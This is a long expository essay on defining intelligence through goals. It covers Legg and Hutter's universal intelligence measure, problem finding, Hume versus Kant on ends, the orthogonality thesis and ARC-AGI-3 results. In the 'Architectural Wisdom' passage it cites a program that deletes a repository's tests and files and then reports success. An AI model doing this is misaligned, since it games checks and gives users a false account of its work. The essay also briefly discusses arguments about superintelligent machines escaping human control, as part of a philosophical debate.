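# Objections to defining intelligence as goal-directed problem solving, and the rival accounts

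## What it means to define intelligence by goals, and why many do

Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). The dominant idea in the AI researchers' entries is that a person, an animal or a machine is intelligent to the degree that it can achieve goals or solve problems, whatever the goals are. This is the goal-based account. Its critics reply that goals are not given in advance, and that the goal is often the observer's rather than the creature's or machine's. Some of them would define intelligence instead by communication, by the relations between living things, or by movement towards a balance with the surroundings. Defenders of the goal-based account have stated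 it with unusual precision, even as a formula, which shows exactly where goals enter the definition.

### Fixed ends and varying means

The account still rests on a contrast that the American psychologist and philosopher William James drew in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings scattered near a magnet fly to it, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card indefinitely, although a short detour round its edge would bring them into contact. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds some other way past. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks it, while Romeo changes his path as often as he must to reach a fixed end. James made the same point with an upturned jar under water. Air bubbles rising beneath it lodge against the glass, while a frog short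 of breath swims back down and out under the rim. He took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the sign of a mind.

Nobody could tell Romeo from the filings by watching one unobstructed approach. The difference appears only when someone changes the obstacles, and the behaviour changes to suit while the outcome stays the same. So from the start the account concerns what a system would do across many situations. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, a recent attempt to bring physics, biology, humans and AI under one goal-based theory, keeps James's line in almost the same place: natural physical systems do not make goals, choose among alternative paths or correct their errors on the way. (Hochberg does allow them a bare minimum of intelligence, because physical processes can sometimes create local order.)

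### A problem as states, moves and a test

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, expressed the idea of a fixed end and a varying path in a form that a computer can work on. For them, a problem has a starting state, a set of permitted moves that turn one state into another, and a test for success. The problem space consists of the states that the moves can reach. Solving the problem means finding a route through that space from the start to a state that passes the test.

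The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a standard example. It has three pegs in a row and three disks stacked by size on the left peg, with the largest at the bottom. A move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, but never on top of a smaller disk. The test is whether all three disks are on the right-hand peg. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of the disks on each peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. Each state has two or three legal moves.

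A player who moved at random would eventually solve the puzzle, but Newell and Simon's program, the General Problem Solver, used a better method. It compared the present state with the desired one, picked out an important difference, and looked for a move that would remove it. If something blocked that move, the program made clearing the obstruction a subgoal. In the three-disk puzzle, the main difference is that the large disk is on the left peg and should be on the right. It cannot move while other disks are on top of it or on the right peg. The first subgoal is to move the other two to the middle peg, which takes three moves: small disk to the right, medium disk to the middle, small disk onto the medium one. Then the large disk moves to the right. Three more moves complete the solution: small disk to the left, medium disk to the right, small disk to the right. These seven moves are the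 fewest possible.

With twenty disks, the space has about 3.5 billion states, and the same reasoning gives a route of about a million moves without searching the rest. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers like an immense search space, a definition that Legg and Hutter reprint.

The solver in this picture produces its own subgoals, but they all derive from a goal it did not produce. Neither the disks nor the moves make the right-hand peg the goal. Changing the test to "all disks on the middle peg" creates a different problem with the same 27 states and legal moves. Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 of behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system", but in the puzzle the ends are those of whoever wrote the test.

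### From a sentence to a measure

John McCarthy, another founder of AI, gave the best-known short version of this account: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" excludes strength, money and good tools, which also help people get what they want. He added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees.

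In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what existing definitions of intelligence have in common so that they could express it mathematically. They started from ten definitions, nearly all by psychologists, and found that almost all treat intelligence as a property of an individual who interacts with an environment, relate it to success or profit, and stress learning and adaptation to situations the individual could not have foreseen. They reasoned that success implies some objective, which led to their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and acts on them.

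The step from "success" to "goals" takes considerable interpretation. In Legg and Hutter's longer collection, the word "goal" occurs in nine of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers but in only two of the thirty-five by psychologists. Many of the psychologists wrote of learning, abstract thought, or adjusting to an environment. Legg and Hutter read adjustment as the pursuit of a goal, but a supporter of the equilibrium account can read the same definitions differently.

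An agent needs some way to find out what its goal is. A psychologist can explain a task to a person, but not to a rat or to most machines, and building in a goal from the start would tie each agent to a single purpose. Legg and Hutter therefore borrow the animal trainer's method. Alongside its ordinary observations, the agent receives a reward, a signal that indicates how good its present situation is. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what happens, and with one, almost any goal can be restated as making the total reward as large as possible. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always reward, but the environment can give reward for winning a game, solving a puzzle or finding food, so in a broader sense the goal can be anything. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, uses the same arrangement.

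Their example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both 50-cent coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation, which here means everything that has happened so far. With fair coins, the policy "always guess one" is the best and earns an average of 50 cents a round. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, that policy averages only 32 cents, while a policy that keeps count of the heads and switches to guessing two averages 64 cents a round after switching.

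Even with a reward function, "success" is ambiguous. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends eighty rounds exploring, at 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. The first leads by 90 to 36 after a hundred rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after a thousand. Which agent ranks higher depends on how much weight later rewards get. Legg and Hutter did not want a definition with an adjustable setting, so they allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then defines both the goal and the preference for early or late reward.

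Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by expected rather than actual success. In another of their examples, a stranger lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins each note by saying "Yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learnt to say "Yes" every time, but the stranger has planned from the beginning to shoot anyone who says it in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

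### Universal intelligence

What remains is to combine an agent's results in many environments into one number. Legg and Hutter call the number universal intelligence and define it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following.

- Υ(π), a Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The agent is identical with its policy: a rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the probability of each next action.
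- μ is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The goal is in here.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
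- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum. Each additional bit of program halves it.

The weights are necessary because E is infinite, so a sum with equal weights would not work. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests tacitly reward applying this principle. A child who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

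To see how the sum behaves, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and two agents. Agent A does very well in the simplest environment and poorly in the other two. Agent B does moderately well in the simplest and well in the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
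| First | 2 bits | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | | | 0.256 | 0.253 |

A wins narrowly, although B's unweighted average over the three environments is far higher (0.73 to 0.43). If the complexities of the first two environments are swapped, so that the first takes 3 bits and the second 2, A's total falls to 0.169 and B's rises to 0.291. B is then clearly the more intelligent, even though neither agent behaves any differently.

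Whether the first environment is simpler than the second depends on the language used to write the programs. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The rules of chess make a very short program on a machine with a built-in command for chess, but take many lines on a machine without one. By a well-known theorem, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity, because any such machine can imitate any other by using a translating program. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a description a million bits long. In the formula, though, the complexity is an exponent, so one extra bit cuts a weight in half, and the result in the toy case depended on a single bit each way.

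Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machine is simple, but concede that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the right one. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is entirely subjective, since nothing rules out an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine. The formula therefore defines what it means to do well in general only after someone has decided which environments are simple.

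### Learning from little, and working with too little

Universal intelligence measures results, but a machine's results can depend on things other than intelligence. A chess program, for example, may play superbly because its programmers put centuries of chess knowledge into it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much it practised, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million.

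Legg and Hutter's measure already accounts for part of this, because an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns, but it doesn't penalize an agent for built-in knowledge. Chollet's change concerns how a system comes to succeed, and he keeps the same idea of a task. Tasks still come from outside the system, each with its own scoring rule, and an evaluator chooses which tasks to average over.

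The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, moves further away. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient" he means that the system has limited processing power and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment, each with its own time pressure, and that there is no restriction on what someone may tell it or ask it to do. Ordinary computation needs a well-defined problem, a known procedure and enough time to run it. Wang thinks a system needs intelligence when at least one of these is missing. The opposite of intelligence, for him, is an ability that never changes, such as an animal's instinct or a fixed computer program.

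Wang counts a system as adaptive if it adjusts sensibly in light of its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. This takes Legg and Hutter's point about the stranger and the ten-dollar notes further, since Wang also drops the long-run score. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin accept most of Wang's definition but would give success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring it closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

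Wang also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether intelligence depends on how efficiently an agent uses computing resources. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, considers every computable environment and every possible future before each action, which no real computer could do. Wang observes that people do not usually regard trying every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat had human powers of learning and problem solving, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The example shows that efficiency is not the whole of intelligence, but it does not show that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would be intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that their definition would count such a table as intelligent if it worked in a wide enough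 range of environments, because its inner workings do not matter to them.

On goals, Wang's departure is only partial. In his reasoning program, NARS, new tasks come from outside, through observation and communication, and from the system's own reasoning. This goes beyond what the Tower of Hanoi allows, because the internal tasks compete for the system's time and their priority depends on its experience. Wang still defines intelligence by how the system handles tasks once it has them, and does not require it to have found a task worth doing.

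### Why the account attracts so many

The greatest attraction of defining intelligence by goals is probably how widely the definition applies. The Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in written conversation, measures resemblance to people, and a machine may fail it by doing arithmetic too fast. Human intelligence tests rely on assumptions about the test-taker that may not hold for a computer. A program with only separate routines for number series and verbal analogies might score respectably but be useless for anything else. A definition by goals doesn't mention language, neurons or human upbringing, so in principle it applies to a dog, a fly or a robot on the same terms.

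Defining intelligence by goals also avoids the need to list mental faculties. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but abstract thinking then needs its own definition. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities. Memory, planning and reasoning count in so far as they help an agent succeed, and so would a capacity that no human has. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hypothesis about where these abilities come from, which is that perception, knowledge, learning and the rest may all be understood as serving to maximise reward. This goes further than the definition, because one can measure intelligence by reward without believing that pursuing reward is enough to produce it.

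Nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case, but the formula still gives definite results for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many and not an especially simple one. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher than both. With a longer memory, it also masters environments that reward alternating between two actions. If it can look two steps ahead, it will climb a slide for no reward to get the reward for sliding down. These rankings agree with ordinary judgement, which is some evidence for the formula, though the agents are so simple that their order was hardly in doubt.

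A practical test has to approximate, so Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable relative that also takes running time into account. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test is narrower but uses related principles. People continue letter series or fill gaps in them, and the series are graded by complexity (an easy one is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m). People who took the test produced intuitively reasonable results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that it doesn't include an environment that responds to what the person does.

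Finally, the account is neutral about values. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist whose definition is among Legg and Hutter's ten, described intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, and gave good grades, basketball and acting as examples of what different people want. On this view, a forger and a surgeon can be equally intelligent, and calling someone intelligent doesn't imply approval of their goals. This is an advantage for anyone comparing very different systems, because they don't first have to agree on which goals are good.

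Legg and Hutter also argue against leaving goals out altogether. They concede that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in the abstract, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This is a strong argument for measuring intelligence through goals, but it is weaker as an account of what intelligence is, since something may exist even if a given test can't detect it.

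### Where the goals come from

The goal in the Tower of Hanoi came from whoever set the puzzle. In Legg and Hutter's formula it comes from the environment, which they acknowledge is a convenience. Strictly, they write, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and the universe does not itself contain rewards for particular agents. In humans the interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But an agent that controlled its own reward could award itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment, but they treat it as part of the environment because that is enough for their purposes. So the formula does not cover how goals are formed, and the first objection is that much of what people admire as intelligence happens at that stage, before there is a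 problem to solve.

Another doubt is whether a goal is a fact about the system at all. Experimenters who test an animal choose the task and the reward, and Legg and Hutter warn that it is then hard to separate how well the animal works out what the task is from how well it performs it. They also remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. That ranking would depend on the goal someone chose to judge them by, without any change in the bacteria themselves. Even Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes having a goal depend on a system's interaction with an observer, according to Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton*.

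The formula also separates a single agent from everything else. Parents, colleagues, language and libraries all belong to μ, the environment in which the agent earns its reward. This division is natural enough for a rat in a maze, but less so for a scientist who depends on a laboratory, or for an ant colony, where drawing the boundary around the ant or around the nest could give different scores. Hochberg keeps goals at the centre of his theory but argues that technology, society and collectives are essential to any general account of intelligence. The critics who define intelligence as a relation also question whether it belongs to individuals at all.

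## The objection that goals have to be formed before they can be pursued

In the Tower of Hanoi, somebody has decided that the disks belong on the right-hand peg before the solver makes a move. Much ordinary thinking takes place before anything so definite exists. A doctor whose patient complains of tiredness has to decide whether to look for anaemia, ask about night shifts or ask about the patient's marriage, and each choice leads to a different problem with a different test for success. Psychologists call this earlier work problem finding: noticing or framing a problem, as opposed to solving one that somebody has already stated. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, regards it as a separate skill from problem solving. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.)

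A defender of the goal-based account could accept this and add problem finding to the list of useful abilities, alongside memory and planning. The doctor wants the patient to get better, and choosing what to look for serves that goal. But some critics make the stronger claim that goals themselves have to be formed, that forming them already involves intelligence, and that a definition based on finished goals leaves out this earlier stage.

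### What a given goal already settles

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) starts from Legg and Hutter's definition and lists what must be in place before anyone can apply it. An agent must have a definite boundary, across which it receives observations and sends out actions. Its environment must have its own rules, which the agent can discover but not change. The agent must begin with some capacities. It also needs a goal, because the environment contains no rewards of its own.

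In their central argument, Weinbaum and Veitas say that without a goal, no state of the world is better than any other, so an agent has nothing to work towards. A goal ranks the states, which makes some events helpful to the agent, others obstacles and most irrelevant. They call this symmetry breaking, a term from physics. For a pencil balanced on its point, all directions are equivalent until it starts to fall in one of them. Whoever supplies the goal therefore settles much of what the agent will treat as important before the agent does anything.

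Weinbaum and Veitas think it would be absurd to answer this objection by making the goal so general that it favours nothing in particular, because any actions that served one part of such a goal would damage another part. Their argument doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which averages an agent's success over environments with very different goals rather than using a single all-purpose goal. But the goal in each environment is complete before the agent arrives, so the objection that goals have to be formed first still applies.

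The boundary between an agent and its environment also has to form. An animal begins as a single cell, which becomes a lump of identical cells and only gradually a body with an inside, an outside and separate organs. Legg and Hutter's formula can score the finished animal but doesn't cover the process that made it distinct from its surroundings. Weinbaum and Veitas also object that the definition excludes agents who meet without knowing each other's goals and form new ones as they interact. This goes a little too far, since Legg and Hutter's environments can contain any other agent that a computer could simulate. But that agent's ways of responding would already be part of the environment's rules, whereas two real negotiators may end up with goals that neither had when they met.

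### Intelligence as the formation of an agent

Weinbaum and Veitas conclude that general intelligence begins with forming problems, well before solving them. They call the process by which agents, their surroundings and their goals take shape together "open-ended intelligence". They ask what it means to become intelligent rather than what it means to be intelligent.

The idea comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. In the picture that Western philosophy inherited from Aristotle, the world consists of individuals with stable properties, and a theory of how things come about explains how one individual turns into another. Simondon thought that individuation, the process in which individuals form, is more basic than the individuals themselves. He saw an individual as a temporary resting point in this process and called it metastable, meaning that it holds for now but still contains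 tensions that could change it.

An argument between two people illustrates individuation. While they keep talking without agreeing, the situation is metastable, and their wish to persuade each other drives it on. Settling a point limits what either can sensibly say next, but what they say next may lead them to revise that point. Nobody could have deduced the outcome beforehand from a general rule. The set of possible states can also change during individuation, whereas the 27 states of the Tower of Hanoi all exist from the start and no move can add another.

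Weinbaum and Veitas outline how an agent could form in a network of simple elements, none of which has a goal. By chance, some elements affect one another more than they affect the rest. Information integration, a measure from neuroscience, identifies these clusters by comparing how closely their members' states vary with one another and with everything outside. If elements that already vary together also become more likely to interact again, a chance cluster acquires a recognisable boundary. Connections in the brain strengthen in a similar way when neurons are active together. Eventually the processes inside the cluster may form a closed loop, each helping to maintain the conditions for the others. Some outside events then support the loop and others threaten it, so the cluster has something like a goal. Members can join or leave, and after many small changes, quite different events may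 support or threaten the loop.

This describes how a goal might arise, a question that Legg and Hutter set aside. It is less clear whether the process should be called intelligence. Even if goals have to form before anyone can pursue them intelligently, their formation need not be a kind of intelligence. A heart has to form before it can pump blood, but its formation isn't a kind of pumping.

Weinbaum and Veitas reply, in effect, that the process also solves problems, and they concede that they do not depart radically from the idea of intelligence as problem solving. They see an organism as a solution to a problem that nobody had stated and that can be identified only by working backwards from the organism. Their main example is evolution, which they think deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does. But if the problem can be identified only in hindsight, someone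 has to identify it, and another observer might identify a different one. The idea is also so broad that they attribute some limited intelligence to stars, rivers, buildings and wars, which blurs the line James drew between Romeo and the iron filings.

### Deciding what matters

A narrower version of the objection starts with an agent that already exists. Suppose someone's car won't start on the morning of a job interview. She could work on the engine, call a taxi, ask to hold the interview by video or decide that she never much wanted the job. Each response addresses a different problem, with its own moves and its own test for success, and the situation alone does not settle which problem she has. She also ignores nearly everything around her, such as the colour of the car and the price of bread, without having to consider and reject each item.

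The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues call this ability relevance realization. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that all organisms need it, even bacteria. A computer program works in a small world, where somebody has already listed the possible moves and defined success. An organism lives in a large world, where nobody has done this for it, so it must turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem before rules of reasoning can help. Jaeger and colleagues trace this ability to the way living things continually rebuild and maintain themselves, and conclude that no algorithm could capture it completely.

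Their conclusion about algorithms goes well beyond the point about large worlds. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the same theory into computational principles for organising more information than a system can attend to at once. This attempt suggests that the line between organisms and algorithms is not obvious, though a program may reproduce only part of a process.

For the goal-based account, the more important question is whether an agent can judge relevance without already having a goal. The taxi is relevant because the woman wants to get to the interview. *Realize What Matters* partly answers the question by arguing that relevance depends on what one is trying to accomplish, but also emerges through continued interaction with the surroundings, so goals alone are not enough. A critic can fairly say that having a goal is only the start of knowing what to do, but this doesn't yet show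 that intelligence produces the goal.

Some writers trace goals to the body. Bruiger holds that things matter to an organism because it depends on its environment to stay alive, and that nothing matters to a machine in this way. An animal in an experiment may therefore fit the test into its own purposes, and so have a different task from the one the experimenter set. Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, uses the term "problem-seeking" for the bodily and emotional process that gives people goals such as food or self-fulfilment.

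Many goals may well come from needs, but having a need takes no great intelligence. Hunger requires no thought, and a dull animal gets as hungry as a clever one. If all goals were like hunger, a defender of the goal-based account could take them as given and use the word "intelligence" for how the animal pursues them. The objection therefore depends on cases in which thinking changes what someone wants.

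### Whether reason can judge ends

The philosopher Sasha Mudd makes this stronger claim in an essay published in the magazine *Aeon* in autumn 2026. Science and Culture's *The Exceptional Place of Human Reason* (2026) quotes her description of a lecture at which a computer scientist said that large language models optimise and get better at it through experience, and that this is intelligence. Mudd thinks the remark revives one side of an old dispute. David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions", meaning that we get our ends from desire and use reason to find the means. Immanuel Kant held, in Mudd's summary, that we can also use reason to ask whether an end is worthy of us, whether anyone could justify it, and whether pursuing it treats other people as persons or as mere tools.

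The philosopher Bai Tongdong makes a similar point about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. According to City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*, his view is that AlphaGo mastered the game but never decided that playing it mattered.

One of Kant's examples shows how reason might criticise a plan. A man who needs money considers borrowing some and promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone in need should do the same. He could not, because people would stop believing such promises, and his plan depends on their belief. The man can find this fault by reasoning, whatever he wants. But the fault is in how he would get the money, not in his wish for it, and many pointless ends would pass the same test. Kant's other requirement, never to treat a person merely as a means, goes further because it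 would also rule out some ends, such as dominating others for its own sake.

Hume could explain much of this without holding that reason determines our ends. Someone who wants a fruit because it looks delicious may stop wanting it on learning that it tastes foul. Reason has corrected a belief, and the desire has ended as a result. Hume thought that a desire that doesn't rest on a false belief cannot be contrary to reason. He accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

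But Hume did not think such a preference was acceptable. Downes (2026), in a commentary on Mudd's *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, points out that Mudd omits the moral sense, which Hume included among the passions. With a moral sense, people can condemn an end because of how they feel about it, and they can learn to feel differently through experience and conversation. So people's evaluation of their ends doesn't decide between Hume and Kant, who disagree about which faculty does the evaluating.

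The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could be vastly more intelligent than any human and have making paper clips as its only final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A follower of Kant could agree that the paper-clip machine would be highly intelligent in that sense, but add that it would be badly lacking in reason.

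In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) calls the missing capacity wisdom. On this account, intelligence is the capacity to optimise for a given goal, while wisdom is the capacity to question whether the goal deserves to be optimised. In one example, a program told to clean up a code repository deletes the tests and some inconvenient files, then reports success. Chang answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would question its goals anyway partly by citing the orthogonality thesis. But Bostrom had already restricted the word "intelligence" to skill with means, so his thesis can't show that the restriction is correct. The example doesn't quite fit either, because whoever gave the instruction presumably wanted working software, and a program that understood instructions better would have kept the tests without questioning any final goal.

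Omeonga wa Kayembe criticises the orthogonality thesis by arguing that, in people, setting goals and pursuing them constantly shape each other. That may be true, but Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a fact about people doesn't rule out a machine that works differently.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more damaging criticism in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They examine a common argument that AI could destroy humanity. One premise is that machines may become superintelligent and escape human control. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is that a superintelligent machine could have any goal. Müller and Cannon say the premises use "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise involves general intelligence, because a machine that surpassed people in every respect would also need to be able to think about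 its own goals. They find the second plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach goals whatever they are. A machine with general intelligence might think about its goal of making paper clips and lose interest in it, while a purely instrumental machine might never escape human control.

Bostrom's defenders can answer that thinking about a goal needn't weaken it. If the machine judged its goal by its only standard, the number of paper clips, it would see that giving up the goal would lead to fewer paper clips, so it would keep the goal. This answer works if an agent can judge a goal only by that goal itself or by another goal.

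### Where the chain of goals stops

Defenders of the goal-based account often say that revising a goal always means checking whether it serves a further goal. The Philippine Star's *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* (2026), a column prompted by an *Aeon* article on AI, gives the example of a call centre that rewards its staff for keeping calls short, so they start cutting customers off. A manager who notices this and drops the target has questioned a goal by asking whether short calls help customers. If someone asks her why that matters, she may say that customers who get help come back and spend money. Each goal turns out to be a subgoal of another. The General Problem Solver also worked with subgoals, but it didn't have to detect mistaken ones.

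This seems to lead to a regress, because judging each goal would require a further goal. Hume wrote in 1751 that if you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume argued that the chain of reasons can't go on forever, so people must want some things for their own sake.

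So the higher-goal reply can avoid an infinite regress by ending with a goal that nobody arrived at by reasoning. This is consistent, but the final goal has to be explained by evolution, upbringing or a programmer. The goal-based account then covers every revision of a goal except a revision of the final one.

There probably doesn't have to be a final goal behind all the others, either. Someone who cares about her work and her friends may adjust what she expects of each in light of the other, without measuring both against a third thing she cares about more. Other goals are too vague for anyone to look for means to them. The philosopher David Wiggins gave the example of wanting an interesting holiday, where the main difficulty is deciding what would count as one. If a person settles on walking in the Pyrenees, the walk is the interesting holiday, not a means to it. In Newell and Simon's terms,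 she is writing the test for success. Her original wish rules out a week of filing tax returns, but it is too vague to determine the test.

A defender can describe these cases in terms of goals too. The woman with two commitments has the goal of a balanced life, the holidaymaker has the goal of a suitable definition, and Kant's borrower has the goal of acting consistently. But if any standard can count as a goal, no case could count against the claim that a higher goal guides every revision, and the claim is only a decision about how to use the word "goal". If a goal is instead a state that the agent is trying to bring about, Kant's test isn't one, because the borrower uses it to check whether he may carry out his plan, and it adds no new state for him to bring about.

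### Art students who had to set their own problem

The best-known evidence that problem finding matters comes from an experiment that psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi ran in the 1960s and described in *The Creative Vision* (1976). Thirty-one male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago came one at a time into a studio with twenty-seven objects. Each chose as many objects as he liked, arranged them and drew a still life. The researchers told him to make a drawing that pleased him, but didn't specify what it should show or how to judge when it was good.

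Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi recorded how many objects each student handled before he started to draw, how closely he explored them, how unusual his choices were, and how the drawing then developed. Some students settled on an arrangement quickly and spent their time carrying it out, while others left the arrangement open, and the final structure of their pictures appeared late or changed along the way. Experts who didn't know how the students had worked then rated the drawings. The students who had explored more tended to get higher ratings for originality, but their advantage in craftsmanship was much weaker. This suggests that finding a good problem and executing the work well are partly separate abilities.

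The researchers followed up with the students several years after art school, when roughly half had given up art, and again about eighteen years after the experiment. Those who had done more problem finding in the studio tended to be more successful artists, although the relationship was modest.

The students' work with some objects for an hour or so predicted something about their careers, which is striking. But the sample of thirty-one men from a single art school was small and unusual, and success in art also depends on money, dealers and luck. The study measured originality, so someone who distinguishes creativity from intelligence can accept every result and keep the goal-based account. The study also doesn't refute Hume, because a student who turned an object over in his hands may have been searching for an arrangement that gave him a certain feeling. It does support the claim that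 people with similar training differ in how they form a problem, and that the difference affects what they achieve.

### Games that come without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a test of AI systems, comes closer to measuring this ability directly. It consists of unfamiliar games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games extend the definition of intelligence by Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, to situations where the player must also work out what to aim for. The foundation lists goal-setting as one of four abilities that the games test, along with exploration, modelling and planning.

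The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human benchmark for a level is 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, the system gets the square of one tenth, or 1 per cent, for that level. The often-quoted human score of 100 per cent is instead the share of games that people can solve, though not every person can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed at the first attempt.

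When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two very different scores from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both.

| Harness | What the model keeps between turns | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
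| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning as well, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% |

With the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. The Standard score is the fair one for comparing different companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had played with the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed much of Sol's difficulty to that harness. When Sol could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. A low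 score may therefore mean that a system loses track of what it has learned, rather than that it can't work out the aim of a game.

The results undermine any claim that machines can succeed only after someone has told them what success looks like, but they don't show that machines can decide what is worth doing. The designers fixed a winning condition for every level, and the AI system learns from the standard prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals". So the player has to discover a test for success that already exists. Similarly, an archaeologist needs intelligence to reconstruct the rules of a lost board game, but she doesn't decide what the object of the game should be. The art students had more to decide, because there was no correct drawing for them to discover.

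## The objection that observers read goals into animals

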